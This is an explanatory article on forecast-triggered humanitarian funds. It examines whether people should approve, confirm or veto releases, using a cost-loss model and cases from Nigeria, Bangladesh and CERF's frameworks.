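# Human approval of emergency funds released by forecasts

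## How forecast-triggered emergency funds work and where a person can approve them

Anticipatory action is humanitarian help that arrives after a warning and before a disaster's main effects. A fund, government or insurer sets money aside, specifies in writing which forecast or measurement will release it, and decides in advance what it will pay for. Practitioners call the release rule a trigger, and it is usually a threshold, such as a river flow or wind speed. Some schemes release the money as soon as a forecast crosses the threshold, while others require one or more people to agree first. Schemes differ a good deal in who must agree and what they may refuse.

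### Why agree the money in advance

Disaster relief has mostly been funded through appeals, in which agencies count the damage, ask donors for money and wait. *Anticipatory Action*, a 2024 briefing note from the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA) and disaster risk office (UNDRR), classifies disaster finance by when the money is arranged and when it arrives. With an appeal, both happen after the disaster. Contingency loans and most kinds of insurance are arranged beforehand but pay out afterwards. Anticipatory finance is arranged and paid out before the disaster.

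The 2011 drought in the Horn of Africa is the usual example of the harm done by relying on appeals. *Could we deliver aid before a disaster strikes?* (Bollag, 2018) reports that an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 people died, especially in Somalia. Save the Children and Oxfam later found that signs of the crisis had appeared by August 2010, before the rains began to fail that October. No funding was tied to those signs, so donors could wait. Owen Barder of the Center for Global Development told Bollag that one reason to wait is that politicians gain less from averting a disaster than from rescuing people after one. Accounting rules can also delay spending. According to *From pilot to policy* (Katch, 2026), strict audit rules in the Philippines made it hard for local authorities to spend disaster budgets before a storm hit, and part of the money went unspent.

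Agreeing on funding in advance lets people make the decision at a calmer time, and it also changes who makes it. "It's not somebody else who gets to decide," Daniel Clarke of the Centre for Disaster Protection told Insurance Day, speaking of countries that know beforehand how much they will receive and when.

National Red Cross societies began small pilots in 2014, in countries including Bangladesh, Mozambique and Peru. In 2017 the Bangladesh society gave about US$60 each to 1,039 households shortly before the Brahmaputra flooded. In follow-up surveys by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, 40 per cent fewer of these households lost livestock or had to sell it than households without the payment, and half as many took high-interest loans. The surveys covered only one flood and were done by the organisation running the scheme, but the results helped the idea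 gain support. The Federation opened a dedicated fund in 2018. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) followed in 2019 with its first framework (the UN's word for a scheme's written agreement), which covered drought in Somalia and under which it released US$15 million in 2020 (CERF, 2025).

The main source on the current scale of anticipatory action is Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action in 2025* (2026), an annual survey of the organisations involved. According to its summary, *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026), these organisations activated frameworks 146 times in 54 countries during 2025, released almost US$120 million and reached 9.6 million people. A scheme activates its framework when it declares the trigger met and starts its plan. The 9.6 million includes people who received only an early warning.

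The Anticipation Hub counted 47 activations in 2022, 98 in 2023 and 121 in 2024. Funding rose from US$53.8 million in 2022 to US$198 million in 2023, according to PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action in 2024*, but then fell to US$110.7 million. Appeals remain the norm, and Development Initiatives' *Falling short?* puts the budgets of anticipatory action frameworks at under 1 per cent of international humanitarian assistance in 2023, although about a fifth of humanitarian responses between 2014 and 2017 dealt with foreseeable crises.

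### Trigger, plan and finance

Every scheme of this kind has a trigger, an action plan and finance. CERF adds a fourth component, learning, by paying for studies of how each activation went.

A trigger that uses a probabilistic forecast needs two numbers: the danger level, which is the size of event that does harm, and the probability at which the scheme acts. *Forecasting hazards, averting disasters* (Wilkinson, Weingärtner and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of 20 millimetres of rain and a 30 per cent chance of exceeding it. Raising either number makes the scheme pay less often. Planners also face a trade-off over lead time, the time between the warning and the disaster. A longer lead time allows more kinds of help, but the forecast is less reliable. Planners therefore often choose "low regrets" actions for the early stage, which are worth taking even if no disaster follows.

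The plan names the activities, the places and the organisations that will do the work. Writing one is slow, and Red Cross officials told Bollag that a national society might need up to two years to work out its protocols. In an automatic scheme, people make most of their judgements while writing the plan, well before any warning.

The money has to be set aside in advance, which ties up funds that might never be released. CERF designs its frameworks for shocks that come roughly once in three to five years and usually commits the money for two years at first. By mid-November 2025, its commitments stood at US$124.7 million across 25 frameworks in 20 countries. Its ordinary grants, by contrast, are largely discretionary, and officials decide on them after a crisis has begun.

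### One release, from river forecast to household

The flood release in Adamawa State, in north-eastern Nigeria, is a clear example of the process. Early in 2025, Tom Fletcher, the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, set aside US$5 million from CERF to be released if forecasts predicted a major flood, allAfrica reported. The Nigeria Humanitarian Fund, which the UN manages within the country, added US$2 million. A team chaired by the Nigerian government designed the trigger with OCHA's data centre. Fletcher endorsed the finished framework on 11 August, according to Katch.

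Less than a month later, the forecast crossed the threshold when the Global Flood Awareness System, a European model that predicts river flow, showed at least 3,132 cubic metres per second at Wuroboki on the Benue River within five days. The World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) dates this to 8 September. Anticipation Hub's *The UN and partners deliver anticipatory actions ahead of floods in Nigeria* (2025) gives 7 September, and adds that the government's hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed the forecast before the US$7 million went out. Fletcher then wrote on X: "I've just allocated $5 million from UN CERF". That wording fits a new decision and a signature under his August decision equally well, so an outsider can't tell which it was.

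WFP received US$1.75 million of the CERF money. The agencies used the national social safety-net registry to help find recipients, and WFP registered, verified and paid them through its payment platform. Each household got 208,182 naira, about US$135, which WFP considers the full minimum expenditure basket for six people. WFP (2025) reported while the waters were rising that about 8,800 households had received the cash within 72 hours of the launch. The number of people reached is less certain. WFP gives figures of 73,370 and "over 75,800", while Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025) gives more than 83,500. The flood came as predicted, according to OCHA's official workshop report, *Nigeria*.

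### Where a person can act

A person can make a decision at five points in this chain. The important design choices are what that person is asked to decide and what happens to the money if they don't respond.

| Point in the chain | Question for the person | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Advance approval, before any warning | Are the plan, the threshold and the budget sound? | There is no scheme |
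| Trigger confirmation, after the warning | Did the forecast or measurement really cross the threshold? | The money waits |
| Release approval, after the warning | Should the money go out? | The money waits |
| Approval of spending, usually after the trigger | Who gets the money, through whom and for what? | The money waits |
| Veto, after the trigger | Is there a reason to stop this release? | The money goes out |

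Fletcher's endorsement in August and the Fijian cabinet's endorsement of a cyclone framework in February 2024 were both advance approvals. The Nigerian agencies' check in September looks like a trigger confirmation, which doesn't include the power to judge whether releasing the money is wise. Written procedures don't always make clear whether officials are confirming a trigger or deciding on a release. In Cuba, OCHA alerts the national authorities when a storm forecast reaches the thresholds, and the authorities then "validate activation", in Katch's phrase. An official could read that as permission to check a wind speed or to refuse the release. Anyone writing such a procedure should specify which is meant before a storm comes.

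Organisations differ widely in how they approve the release of funds. Under the Red Cross protocols that Wilkinson and colleagues reviewed in 2018, experts set and examine the threshold beforehand, and nobody exercises further judgement once a forecast reaches it. At that time, members of the Start Network, a group of aid organisations, treated a forecast as the start of a discussion and decided within 72 hours whether to act, which projects to fund and how much to give. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization took an intermediate approach, using a trigger that staff and local experts cross-checked against conditions on the ground.

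The order of these steps can also change. When Cyclone Chido approached Mozambique in December 2024, the framework there was still a draft. The Emergency Relief Coordinator approved the money two days before landfall on condition that high wind speeds held. The only step left was to check the wind speeds, and CERF paid once they had held.

Even when a payout triggers automatically, someone may still have to approve how the money will be spent. This step is easy to overlook because it comes after everyone has agreed that money is due. African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that insures governments against drought, requires a contingency plan before a government buys cover. After a payout triggers, the government must submit a second, more detailed plan and have it approved before it receives any money. Malawi's early-season policy triggered for the first time in 2024/25, for US$311,037,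 and the money came late. Scherer and Shumba (2025), in *Leveraging insurance for anticipatory action*, attribute the delay to slow satellite data and the approval of the second plan. They do not separate the two causes, so it is unclear how many days the approval alone added.

Stopping a release is useful only while some of the money is unspent. Wilkinson and colleagues describe schemes that halt work before the large costs fall due if later forecasts drop below the threshold. This suits plans that spend in stages, but designers tend to accept that cash already given to households can't be recovered. Under one cyclone policy in Fiji, cooperatives keep the early payout even if the storm turns away.

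If an official does not respond to a forecast, a scheme that requires their approval holds the money, while a scheme that gives them a veto releases it. Suppose the one person with authority over a release like Nigeria's had been on a long flight on Sunday, 7 September 2025. If the scheme required that person's approval, the money would have waited until they landed, and every hour of waiting would have reduced the lead time. If they had a veto with a six-hour window, the money would have gone out after six hours. A veto therefore limits the delay, but when nobody is reviewing, it also allows releases that an attentive reviewer would have stopped. Required approval makes missed events (disasters for which the scheme released nothing) more likely, while a veto makes false alarms (releases after which the disaster does not come) more likely.

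The name on the form matters less than the default. An "approval" that counts as granted after six hours is a veto. The time available for either is the lead time minus the time needed to reach households. On the Nigerian figures that is five days minus three, so two days at most for review and everything else. (WFP also mentions a lead time of 14 to 20 days in the framework, which would have left much more room.)

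### Forecasts, measurements and risk scores

The kind of trigger determines what a reviewer can usefully check. A forecast trigger concerns an event that has not happened yet, so the reading can be correct and the disaster may still not occur. In 2018, Maarten van Aalst of the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre estimated that the best forecasts of major events were right about half the time. A measured trigger concerns an event already under way, such as a rainfall shortage or a river that has risen upstream, so the reviewer has little to check beyond whether the instrument and the arithmetic are right.

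A trigger based on measurements rather than forecasts can still release money early. Hunger comes months after a failed rainy season, so a scheme that monitors soil and vegetation may pay out well before people run short of food. When Wilkinson and colleagues surveyed the field, Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme, Ethiopia's drought scheme and African Risk Capacity all used this kind of monitoring data. The difference between measuring and forecasting matters more for a cyclone, because the damage is already happening by the time anyone can measure the wind on land.

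Many insurance products are parametric, which means they pay on a measured or modelled index, such as rainfall below a set amount. This is faster than indemnity insurance, which pays on losses that an assessor has examined, but it brings basis risk, the risk that the index does not match the damage on the ground. The Pacific Catastrophe Risk Insurance Company pays governments within two weeks after an event. Catastrophe bonds, through which investors carry the risk, also generally pay after the disaster. Scherer and Shumba explain that the Fiji policy for cooperatives combines a forecast trigger with a measured one. Between 48 and 24 hours before predicted landfall, it pays 10, 15 or 20 per cent of the insured sum based on forecast winds. After the storm, it pays up to 80 per cent based on actual wind speed, minus any amount already paid on the forecast.

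Neither kind of trigger determines who receives the money. Agencies use registries and risk scores for that. In its early drought work in Kenya, the Food and Agriculture Organization combined the vulnerability of different places with the severity of the forecast to get a relative priority score. Unlike a trigger, which gives a yes or no on a particular day, a score gives a ranking, so someone still has to decide how far down the list the money goes. Targeting can also fall short when the trigger is right. This happened in Adamawa, where the people who reviewed the activation in November asked for common rules on targeting and verification, and wanted the registries to include people with disabilities, unaccompanied children and survivors of gender-based violence. The scheme covered four local government areas, while floods affected 112 across the region. An official asked to approve the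 release in September could have made the right decision without fixing any of these problems.

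## Deciding whether a person should approve the release

An official who approves every release only delays the money. Whether to require approval therefore depends on how often the official's refusals are right and how much harm the delay does.

Supporters of human approval say that someone should be accountable for public money, that staff on the ground know things the forecast model leaves out, and that a person should catch a broken gauge or a bad model before the money goes out. Opponents reply that approval takes time the scheme may not have, and that approvers face political pressure, fear blame for false alarms, and decide similar cases differently. A designer can quantify most of these claims, starting from the rule for releasing money without a reviewer.

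### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a release costs C, and timely help is worth B if the disaster comes. Suppose also that money sent before no disaster is worth nothing. If p is the chance of disaster once the forecast has crossed the threshold, a release brings pB on average and costs C. The scheme should therefore release when

p > C/B

If help is worth twice what it costs, any chance of disaster above one half justifies a release. The threshold falls to one quarter if help is worth four times its cost.

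This is the cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces to work by Murphy in 1977. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015), in *Forecast-based financing*, applied it to humanitarian funds when they proposed automatic forecast triggers. They count hits (a), false alarms (b) and missed events (c) over n forecasts, and write L for the loss that action would prevent and ΔC for the extra cost of acting in vain. Action is worthwhile when

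L(a + c)/n > C(a + b)/n + ΔC·b/n + L·c/n

Missed events cost the same on both sides, so they cancel out. When ΔC is zero, the condition reduces to a/(a + b) > C/L, so the share of alarms that prove correct must exceed the ratio of cost to loss. This is the rule above, with L in place of B.

The estimate of p, the probability that flooding follows a warning, starts from the forecast. The Global Flood Awareness System runs 51 simulations of a river, and if 10 of them exceed the danger level, the forecast probability is about 20 per cent. A designer has to check this probability against what happened after past warnings. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues cite a pilot in England and Wales in which flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories, so p was 0.25. Emergency responders there said they could do little beyond raising awareness when the probability was below 70 per cent.

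*Managing basis risks effectively* (Thompson and Gibbins, 2026) uses a 75 per cent trigger as an example and points out that, with a reliable forecast, one release in four will precede no disaster, which puts p at 0.75. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* (Bischiniotis, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work in Uganda that chose flood thresholds to keep false alarms below half of all alarms, which puts p at 0.5 or a little more.

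In both cases the designers expect false alarms and have already accounted for them in their calculations. A reviewer who wants to stop the false alarms needs extra information to do better than a rule that is right on average.

### When a review pays

After C and B, the table lists four more quantities that describe the review. The values are made up for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
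|---|---|---|
| C | Money released | 1 |
| B | Value of timely help if disaster comes | 2 |
| Bd | Value of the same help after the review's delay | 1.8 |
| r | Share of false alarms the reviewer stops | 0.5 |
| w | Share of justified releases the reviewer wrongly stops | 0.05 |
| k | Cost of the review itself | 0 |

False alarms make up 1 − p of all releases. The reviewer stops a share r of them and saves C each time, so the average saving is (1 − p)rC. When disaster does come, the reviewer does harm in two ways. Help that they let through arrives late and loses B − Bd. Help that they wrongly stop loses its whole net value, B − C, since the fund keeps its money but nobody receives anything. Review pays when

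(1 − p)rC > p[(1 − w)(B − Bd) + w(B − C)] + k

At p = 0.75 the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.18, so review does more harm than good. On a release of US$5 million, the net loss would be about US$275,000. The reviewer in this example is quite good, stopping half of all false alarms and only one in twenty justified releases, but the delay reduces the value of the help by 10 per cent. Review would break even if the delay reduced it by about 6 per cent. At p = 0.5 the two sides are 0.25 and 0.12, so review is clearly worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when p rises above about 0.68.

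Even a perfect reviewer (r = 1, w = 0) is worth the delay only if p is below C/(C + B − Bd), which is 83 per cent here. A scheme that waits for a 90 per cent forecast has too few false alarms to justify a review that loses a tenth of the benefit through delay.

Now take a reviewer who knows nothing beyond the forecast. Two releases with the same forecast look identical to this person, whether or not disaster follows, so they stop the same share of each and r equals w. Call that share s. The net gain from review becomes

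s(C − pB) − p(1 − s)(B − Bd) − k

Whenever p is above C/B, the first term is negative or zero, and the other two can't be positive. So if the scheme set its threshold correctly, this reviewer can only reduce its value. When the delay is small, refusing nothing (s = 0) does the least harm, but at p = 0.75 the delay still reduces the value by 0.15. Refusing half of all releases reduces it by 0.325. If the threshold is too low, the reviewer might do some good by accident, but raising the threshold would do more good without the delay.

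A better argument for a reviewer who does know more is that the scheme can then act on weaker forecasts. Without review, the illustrative scheme shouldn't release funds when the forecast probability is below 50 per cent. With the reviewer in the table, it is worth releasing them from about 40 per cent, because the reviewer stops half of the additional false alarms. The scheme then sends help for some disasters it would otherwise have missed.

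Money released for a disaster that doesn't happen usually still has some value. In 2022, OCHA staff wrote that their pilots often worked in places so poor that aid would do good even if the shock never came. If V is the value of the money without a disaster, the release threshold falls to (C − V)/(B − V), and a false alarm costs C − V. If V is half of C, the threshold falls from 50 to 33 per cent, and a reviewer can save only half as much by stopping a false alarm.

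A false alarm can also do harm beyond the loss of the released funds. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues mention damage to reputation and the expense of returning supplies to a warehouse. They also describe how farmers in southern Africa planted less in 1998 because of an El Niño drought forecast, and the drought did not come. A household that receives cash is no worse off after a false alarm, but one that follows advice to plant less can be.

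| Change to the example | Saved by review | Lost by review | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, p = 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.18 | No |
| None, p = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Review delays nothing, p = 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Money worth half its cost without disaster, p = 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.18 | No |
| Money worth half its cost without disaster, p = 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.12 | Barely |
| False alarm costs half as much again, p = 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.18 | Barely |
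| Help worth four times its cost, p = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.265 | No |

The last row assumes the same 10 per cent loss from delay. Having a person review the release is harder to justify when a scheme's help does more good, though a cautious official might expect the opposite.

This calculation is imprecise. C is in the budget, but r and w come only from records of past reviews, and a new scheme has none. Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues also caution in *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions* that such calculations value a forecast accurately in real humanitarian settings only under certain conditions. Still, without rough estimates of r and w, a designer has no basis for claiming that a review is worth the delay.

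### How approval uses up the warning

The 10 per cent in the example can be much larger in practice. Thompson and Gibbins, who interviewed six practitioners and surveyed 28 more, start from the trade-off between confidence in the forecast and lead time. The opportunity to act begins when confidence in the forecast is high enough and ends when action would no longer be useful. If confidence comes too late, there is no opportunity to act, which they call an anticipation gap.

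Approval uses up part of this window. Suppose a cyclone forecast becomes confident enough 60 hours before landfall and agencies need 48 hours to get cash to households. That leaves 12 hours for everything else. A six-hour approval fits within that time, but if approval takes a day, the last households receive cash after the storm has hit, too late to move animals or buy food before the shops close. In a case like this, the value of help drops sharply once the window closes rather than declining smoothly, and Bd may fall to a small fraction of B.

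Cyclones often give only two or three days of warning. Thompson and Gibbins write that until recently this was mostly too little time to release funds before a cyclone hit, but faster activation has opened a short window. The Start Network's 72-hour limit for a decision would use up all of it. Wilkinson and colleagues' 2018 review for the think tank ODI reports that members of the network began discussing Hurricane Irma a week before it reached the Caribbean, but uncertainty about where it would hit still delayed action. Starting early didn't help much, because people who are free to wait for a better forecast tend to have a reason to do so.

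Bischiniotis and colleagues model a scheme in which the choice each day is whether to act on the current forecast or wait for a better one. They note that waiting can make sense when acting in vain is very expensive, even though late action prevents less damage. But the designer of an automatic trigger has already made that choice by fixing the probability and the lead time, and an approver reopens it while the time left to act is shrinking.

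Thompson and Gibbins give three ways to turn a gap into an opportunity: shorten the time that operations need, accept a less confident forecast, or improve the forecast. Automated triggers shorten the time. A scheme that requires approval can make time for it by triggering earlier on a less confident forecast, but that brings more of the false alarms that the approver was supposed to stop. If the earlier forecast in the example catches the same disasters and triggering earlier removes all the losses from delay, then by a rough estimate it must be right at least 64 per cent of the time for the reviewed scheme to match an automatic one whose forecast is right 75 per cent of the time. That may be hard to achieve for a cyclone whose track is still uncertain.

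Releasing the money in two stages avoids some of this. The Financial Protection Forum's *Windows of Action* (2025) recommends dual triggers, which release a small sum early for readiness and a larger one closer to the event. Bischiniotis and colleagues found in a Ugandan case study that even weak long-range forecasts became valuable when a more reliable forecast followed. If the review happens while agencies are checking lists and moving supplies, it delays nothing, and the table shows that review is then worthwhile even at 75 per cent.

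OCHA staff found that when the window is as short as seven days, transferring money from CERF to the agencies can be the bottleneck, and some activities are feasible only if agencies spend their own funds first. Agencies will do that more readily when they know the money is coming. A pending approval removes that certainty, so it may cause delays even before the approver begins the review.

The case for human review is much stronger for droughts than for cyclones. The window for acting on a drought lasts weeks or months, so a few days of review make little difference. Seasonal forecasts are also generally less reliable, so a well-informed reviewer has more false alarms to find.

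### Local knowledge and faulty data

Several practitioners told Wilkinson and colleagues that human judgement matters when a crisis is changing. Thompson and Gibbins list factors that a committee can consider but a fixed trigger usually can't account for, including existing needs, politics, overlapping disasters and how much money is left. One of their interviewees recalled a model that predicted a dry landscape when there was a significant flood.

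That story supports using local knowledge, but it is a poor argument for release approval, because the model forecast no flood and the approver would have had nothing to review. The same is true of two alerts to the Start Fund, the Start Network's committee-run fund, for a possible disease outbreak in Madagascar and a rise in displacement across Costa Rica's border. A committee could act on these because it can start a release without a threshold. An approver who can only refuse triggered releases can't do that, so approval leaves the missed events in the formula unchanged.

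Local knowledge can raise r only if it concerns releases that the trigger has already started. An official might know that a dam upstream has room to hold the water, but someone who knows this in September probably knew it in March, when the scheme was setting its threshold. An official might also know that fighting has closed the road to the district. In that case disaster may still come, and the better response is to send the money another way.

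Errors from different sources need different treatment. Thompson and Gibbins heard of automatic weather stations that were developed for another region and malfunctioned in the heavier rain where they were installed. A trigger confirmation, in which a technician compares the reading with a second source, is enough for this kind of error.

Model error makes the decision harder. Thompson and Gibbins distinguish two kinds of basis risk. In the first, the probability is right but the less likely outcome happens. In the second, the probabilities themselves are wrong, so a scheme meant to act at a 75 per cent probability may actually act at 50 per cent. With the numbers above, a review would lose value at 75 per cent but add value at 50 per cent. Distrust of the model is therefore a legitimate reason to want a reviewer, but a better reason to correct the model. One interviewee reset the thresholds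 to get the intended number of activations instead of trusting the model's frequencies.

*CERES* (2026) presents an early warning model for acute hunger. Its author chose the model's coefficients by judgement, and changing them by 20 per cent moves 4 of 43 regions into a different alert tier. The author flags those four regions and keeps all outputs advisory. A fund using such a model could decide in advance to require human approval for those four regions and apply the release rule automatically to the other 39, so that a person reviews the cases where an error is most likely.

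Some human check on the model is reasonable until a scheme has run for enough seasons to test its probabilities. Thompson and Gibbins note that relying on one experienced forecaster who knows the model's biases creates another risk, because that knowledge is lost when the forecaster leaves.

### Blame, politics and inconsistency

A reviewer with good information may still use it badly. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues observe that others blame people who act on a warning if the hazard doesn't arrive, so many employees hesitate to act without certainty. In the Netherlands in 1995, about 200,000 people evacuated and the dykes held. An official who orders an evacuation like that has to explain a visible false alarm, while one who waits can usually point to the uncertainty.

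The effect on decisions can be large. In the example, a wasted release loses 1 and a missed disaster also loses 1 (B − C), so the right threshold is 50 per cent. An approver who minds a false alarm three times as much as a missed disaster will require 75 per cent, and will refuse many releases that the scheme's own arithmetic supports. Even a careful, well-informed approver may do this, because it is a sensible response to how their employer treats mistakes.

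The 2011 famine in Somalia shows the same pattern on a larger scale. According to Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, donors covered only 47 per cent of the UN appeal during several months of urgent warnings, but within two months of the famine declaration they had given more than the original request. In *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, Bailey (2012) blamed the delay on failures of decision-making. At the report's launch, he said that organisations should reward decision-makers for appropriate early action and penalise inappropriate delay (Wired-Gov, 2012). His later work for Chatham House, summarised by GSDRC, found that governments often fail to act because they see political risk in acting and expect no penalty for waiting.

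These cases involve discretionary funding, where nobody had agreed on a threshold or set money aside. An approver in a scheme with a written trigger would be under more pressure to release the money, since refusing means departing from a plan. The fear of a false alarm is probably weaker there but unlikely to disappear.

The best evidence on political pressure comes from the United States, where the president decides whether to declare a major disaster. Reeves (2011) found that electorally competitive states could expect about twice as many declarations as uncompetitive ones after the Stafford Act of 1988, but found no such relationship before it. Garrett and Sobel (2003), in *The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments*, estimated that politics rather than need explained nearly half of all disaster relief. But Reeves cites work by Sylves and Búzás that found no significant role for a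 state's partisanship. He also told Harvard Magazine, for its article *The Politics of Disaster*, that need is the best predictor of a declaration, "bar none", and that the question of political influence arises in marginal cases.

Before a disaster, many decisions could go either way and nobody can inspect the damage yet, so an approver has more room to favour one region over another. A fixed trigger doesn't remove politics, because a minister can still press for a threshold that is easier to meet in their home region. But they have to do so before anyone knows where the flood will come, and in a document that others can read.

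Approvers also differ in how long they take. An Associated Press analysis in the Iron Mountain Daily News (2026) found that President Trump has taken an average of a month and a half to approve major disaster requests in his second term, compared with about three weeks in his first. Obama, Clinton and both Bushes averaged less than two weeks. The disasters differed too, but governors can't tell from the law how long an answer will take.

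Inconsistency also has a financial cost. Thompson and Gibbins explain that larger schemes tend to move from committees to fixed triggers because reinsurers and investors need a trigger they can write into a contract and price. Start Ready, the Start Network's pool with predetermined triggers, can buy reinsurance in case activations exhaust its money. Funds that rely on a committee's judgement usually depend on grants or public money. A scheme that adds a broad power to refuse may therefore lose access to the reinsurance or investment it hoped to use.

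### Accountability for public money

The formula has no term for accountability, and some people would want an official's signature even if requiring it cost a little on average. Thompson and Gibbins take this concern seriously because moving decisions into models reduces people's power, and a model may not be able to take responsibility for the result.

A person can instead take responsibility before the forecast is issued, by approving the rules for release in advance. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues propose written procedures that specify the forecast, the action, its cost and the person who must carry it out. Whoever approves these procedures is responsible for the threshold and the budget, and can defend both with a record of many forecasts. An official who approves a single release can cite only one outcome, which is weak evidence of whether the decision was sound.

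A late signature can also provide less control than it appears to. In June 2025 Kristi Noem, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, required her personal approval for any grant or contract above US$100,000, including those of the disaster agency FEMA. No forecast triggered this spending, which mostly followed disasters, but the rule clearly made payment depend on one person's approval. Democratic staff on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee examined a leaked list of 1,062 requests and counted 1,034 as delayed or still pending that September. The requests she had approved took three weeks on average. The department's spokeswoman had said that Noem reviewed all contracts within 24 hours.

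The new approval came on top of FEMA's existing checks. The minority staff also cite press reports that the number of contracts worth US$99,999 rose sharply, and that FEMA hurried through more than US$11 million for a pier in Florida after a donor contacted Noem. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, dropped the rule on 1 April 2026, when about US$2.2 billion in recovery and mitigation money was waiting for approval, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DHS boss rescinds restrictive $100,000 approval process* (2026).

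The accountability argument is strongest when something has changed since the advance approval. For instance, investigators may have found fraud at the agency due to receive the money, or a new government may have barred the agency from the district. An official then needs a way to stop the release, such as a veto limited to a short written list of reasons. If nobody uses the veto, the money still goes out on time.

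## Approving the plan and the money before the disaster season

CERF, the UN fund that supplied most of the money released in Nigeria, relies on advance approval for its anticipatory schemes. CERF says it provided about half of the world's pre-arranged money for anticipatory action in 2024, so its procedure covers more of this money than any other fund's.

### How CERF approves a framework

The Resident Coordinator, the UN's most senior official in the country, first asks the Emergency Relief Coordinator for a framework. If the answer is yes, the Resident Coordinator leads the design with OCHA, the government and the agencies that will spend the money. The Emergency Relief Coordinator then endorses the framework, initially for two years. When a forecast later crosses the threshold, it triggers what CERF calls "an automated allocation process", and the fund pays for projects it has already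 approved.

The Emergency Relief Coordinator therefore makes two decisions before any warning. The first, according to OCHA (2025), is which countries and hazards to cover. Staff consider how much harm the hazard does, how predictable it is and whether agencies in the country could act in time. The second is whether to endorse the trigger, the plan and the amount. People in the country propose the thresholds, and OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data reviews them. After the endorsement, the process is "more or less automated, requiring little further decision-making". OCHA doesn't list the decisions that remain, which would matter to an agency deciding whether to spend its own money before CERF's arrives.

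CERF's ordinary grants for sudden disasters require several steps after the event. Under the fund's handbook, CERF (2025), the Resident Coordinator has up to a week after the disaster to submit a statement of what the money is for. The Emergency Relief Coordinator decides whether to pay and how much, and the country team then has about a week to write full proposals. CERF releases the money only after its staff review the proposals and the Emergency Relief Coordinator approves them.

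Some of that delay comes from paperwork rather than the decision. When forecasters expect a bad storm or rainy season, a country team can write its proposals early and leave them on file with CERF. The Emergency Relief Coordinator still decides once the emergency has begun, but according to OCHA the money can go out weeks sooner. A fund that keeps human approval of releases could therefore still save a good deal of time by doing the paperwork beforehand.

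Advance approval also changes how CERF chooses the amount. For an ordinary grant, staff estimate how many people need help now. For a framework, they look at the needs that similar past disasters caused and what CERF paid in response. This gives a reasonable sum for a typical bad flood, but the sum stays the same if the flood is much worse. CERF can add an ordinary grant afterwards, but that takes a new decision.

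The endorsement also creates a liability, which is why CERF limits its length. If all US$124.7 million of the fund's commitments were in force, and each framework triggered once in three to five years, CERF would pay out roughly US$25 million to US$42 million in an average year. By mid-November 2025 it had paid US$37.95 million for that year's activations. CERF can therefore promise more than it holds in cash, as long as no global climate event triggers many frameworks at once. It has hired a broker to explore insurance against such a year, and it expects its lowest annual income in a decade. Officials who have approved every release in advance can't ration the money in a bad year, as they could if they approved each release separately, so someone has to check whether the fund can afford all of its frameworks together before endorsing another.

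### The Bangladesh flood pilot of 2020

*Anticipatory Humanitarian Action Pilot* (2020), the written agreement for a CERF scheme in Bangladesh, describes the procedure in unusual detail. The scheme covered floods on the Jamuna, the Bangladeshi name for the Brahmaputra, in five districts. The Resident Coordinator and the agencies endorsed the agreement on 25 June 2020, and the Emergency Relief Coordinator gave advance approval the next day.

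CERF set aside US$5,339,084, close to the US$5.3 million it had provided after the 2019 floods. WFP was to receive US$4.25 million, some of it for the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) was to get US$500,000 and the UN Population Fund (UNFPA) the rest. The plan was mostly to give 4,500 taka in cash, about US$53, to each of 61,500 households.

A team led by the Red Crescent monitored the forecasts and filled in a log twice a day. If a forecast crossed a threshold, the team would confirm this and tell everyone by email and in a WhatsApp group, with a map of the places likely to suffer most. CERF would then immediately send the agencies the approval letters it had already signed. The agencies could start work at once, and had arranged to spend their own money first because bank transfers from CERF would take too long. According to the agreement, there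 would be "no time or opportunity" to change the projects at that stage.

The only human check between the forecast and the letters was therefore the confirmation of the trigger. As soon as the trigger was confirmed, the Resident Coordinator could call a meeting with the agencies and the government to discuss the situation and coordinate with the government's own work. CERF would send the letters whether or not this meeting took place. This is a sensible way to use local knowledge, since an official can warn the agencies about a closed road without holding up the money. But the procedure gave no one at the meeting a veto, even in a case such as fraud at one of the agencies.

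The Emergency Relief Coordinator's approval came only just in time, eight days before the first activation, which CERF dates to 4 July 2020. The global forecast for the river extended more than 15 days ahead, so this was closer to a decision made as a flood approached than "pre-season approval" suggests. WFP and the Red Crescent were still negotiating how to pass on the Red Crescent's share. The Resident Coordinator had circulated the concept note only in May, but the plan came together quickly because the Red Crescent had been working on flood thresholds since 2015.

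CERF guaranteed one automatic payout in two years and would consider any others case by case. A second severe flood in that period would therefore have needed a new approval before CERF released any money.

### Readiness first, cash second

The pilot had two triggers, both measured at the Bahadurabad gauging station. The readiness trigger required a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50 per cent chance that the river would carry over 100,000 cubic metres per second during a three-day period, a flow expected about once in five years. The activation trigger required the government's Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre to predict, five days ahead, that the water would rise more than 0.85 metres above the official danger level. The danger level is set at the height of the fields, and houses usually stand about a metre higher, so the activation threshold is just below people's floors.

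| Organisation | After the ten-day trigger | After the five-day trigger |
|---|---|---|
| WFP | Checks that recipients' mobile accounts work and asks them to keep their phones active | Sends the cash |
| Bangladesh Red Crescent | Collects and scores lists of households, deploys response teams | Gives the final list to the post office, which pays the cash |
| FAO | Identifies households and moves supplies close to them | Provides animal feed, veterinary care and watertight storage drums |
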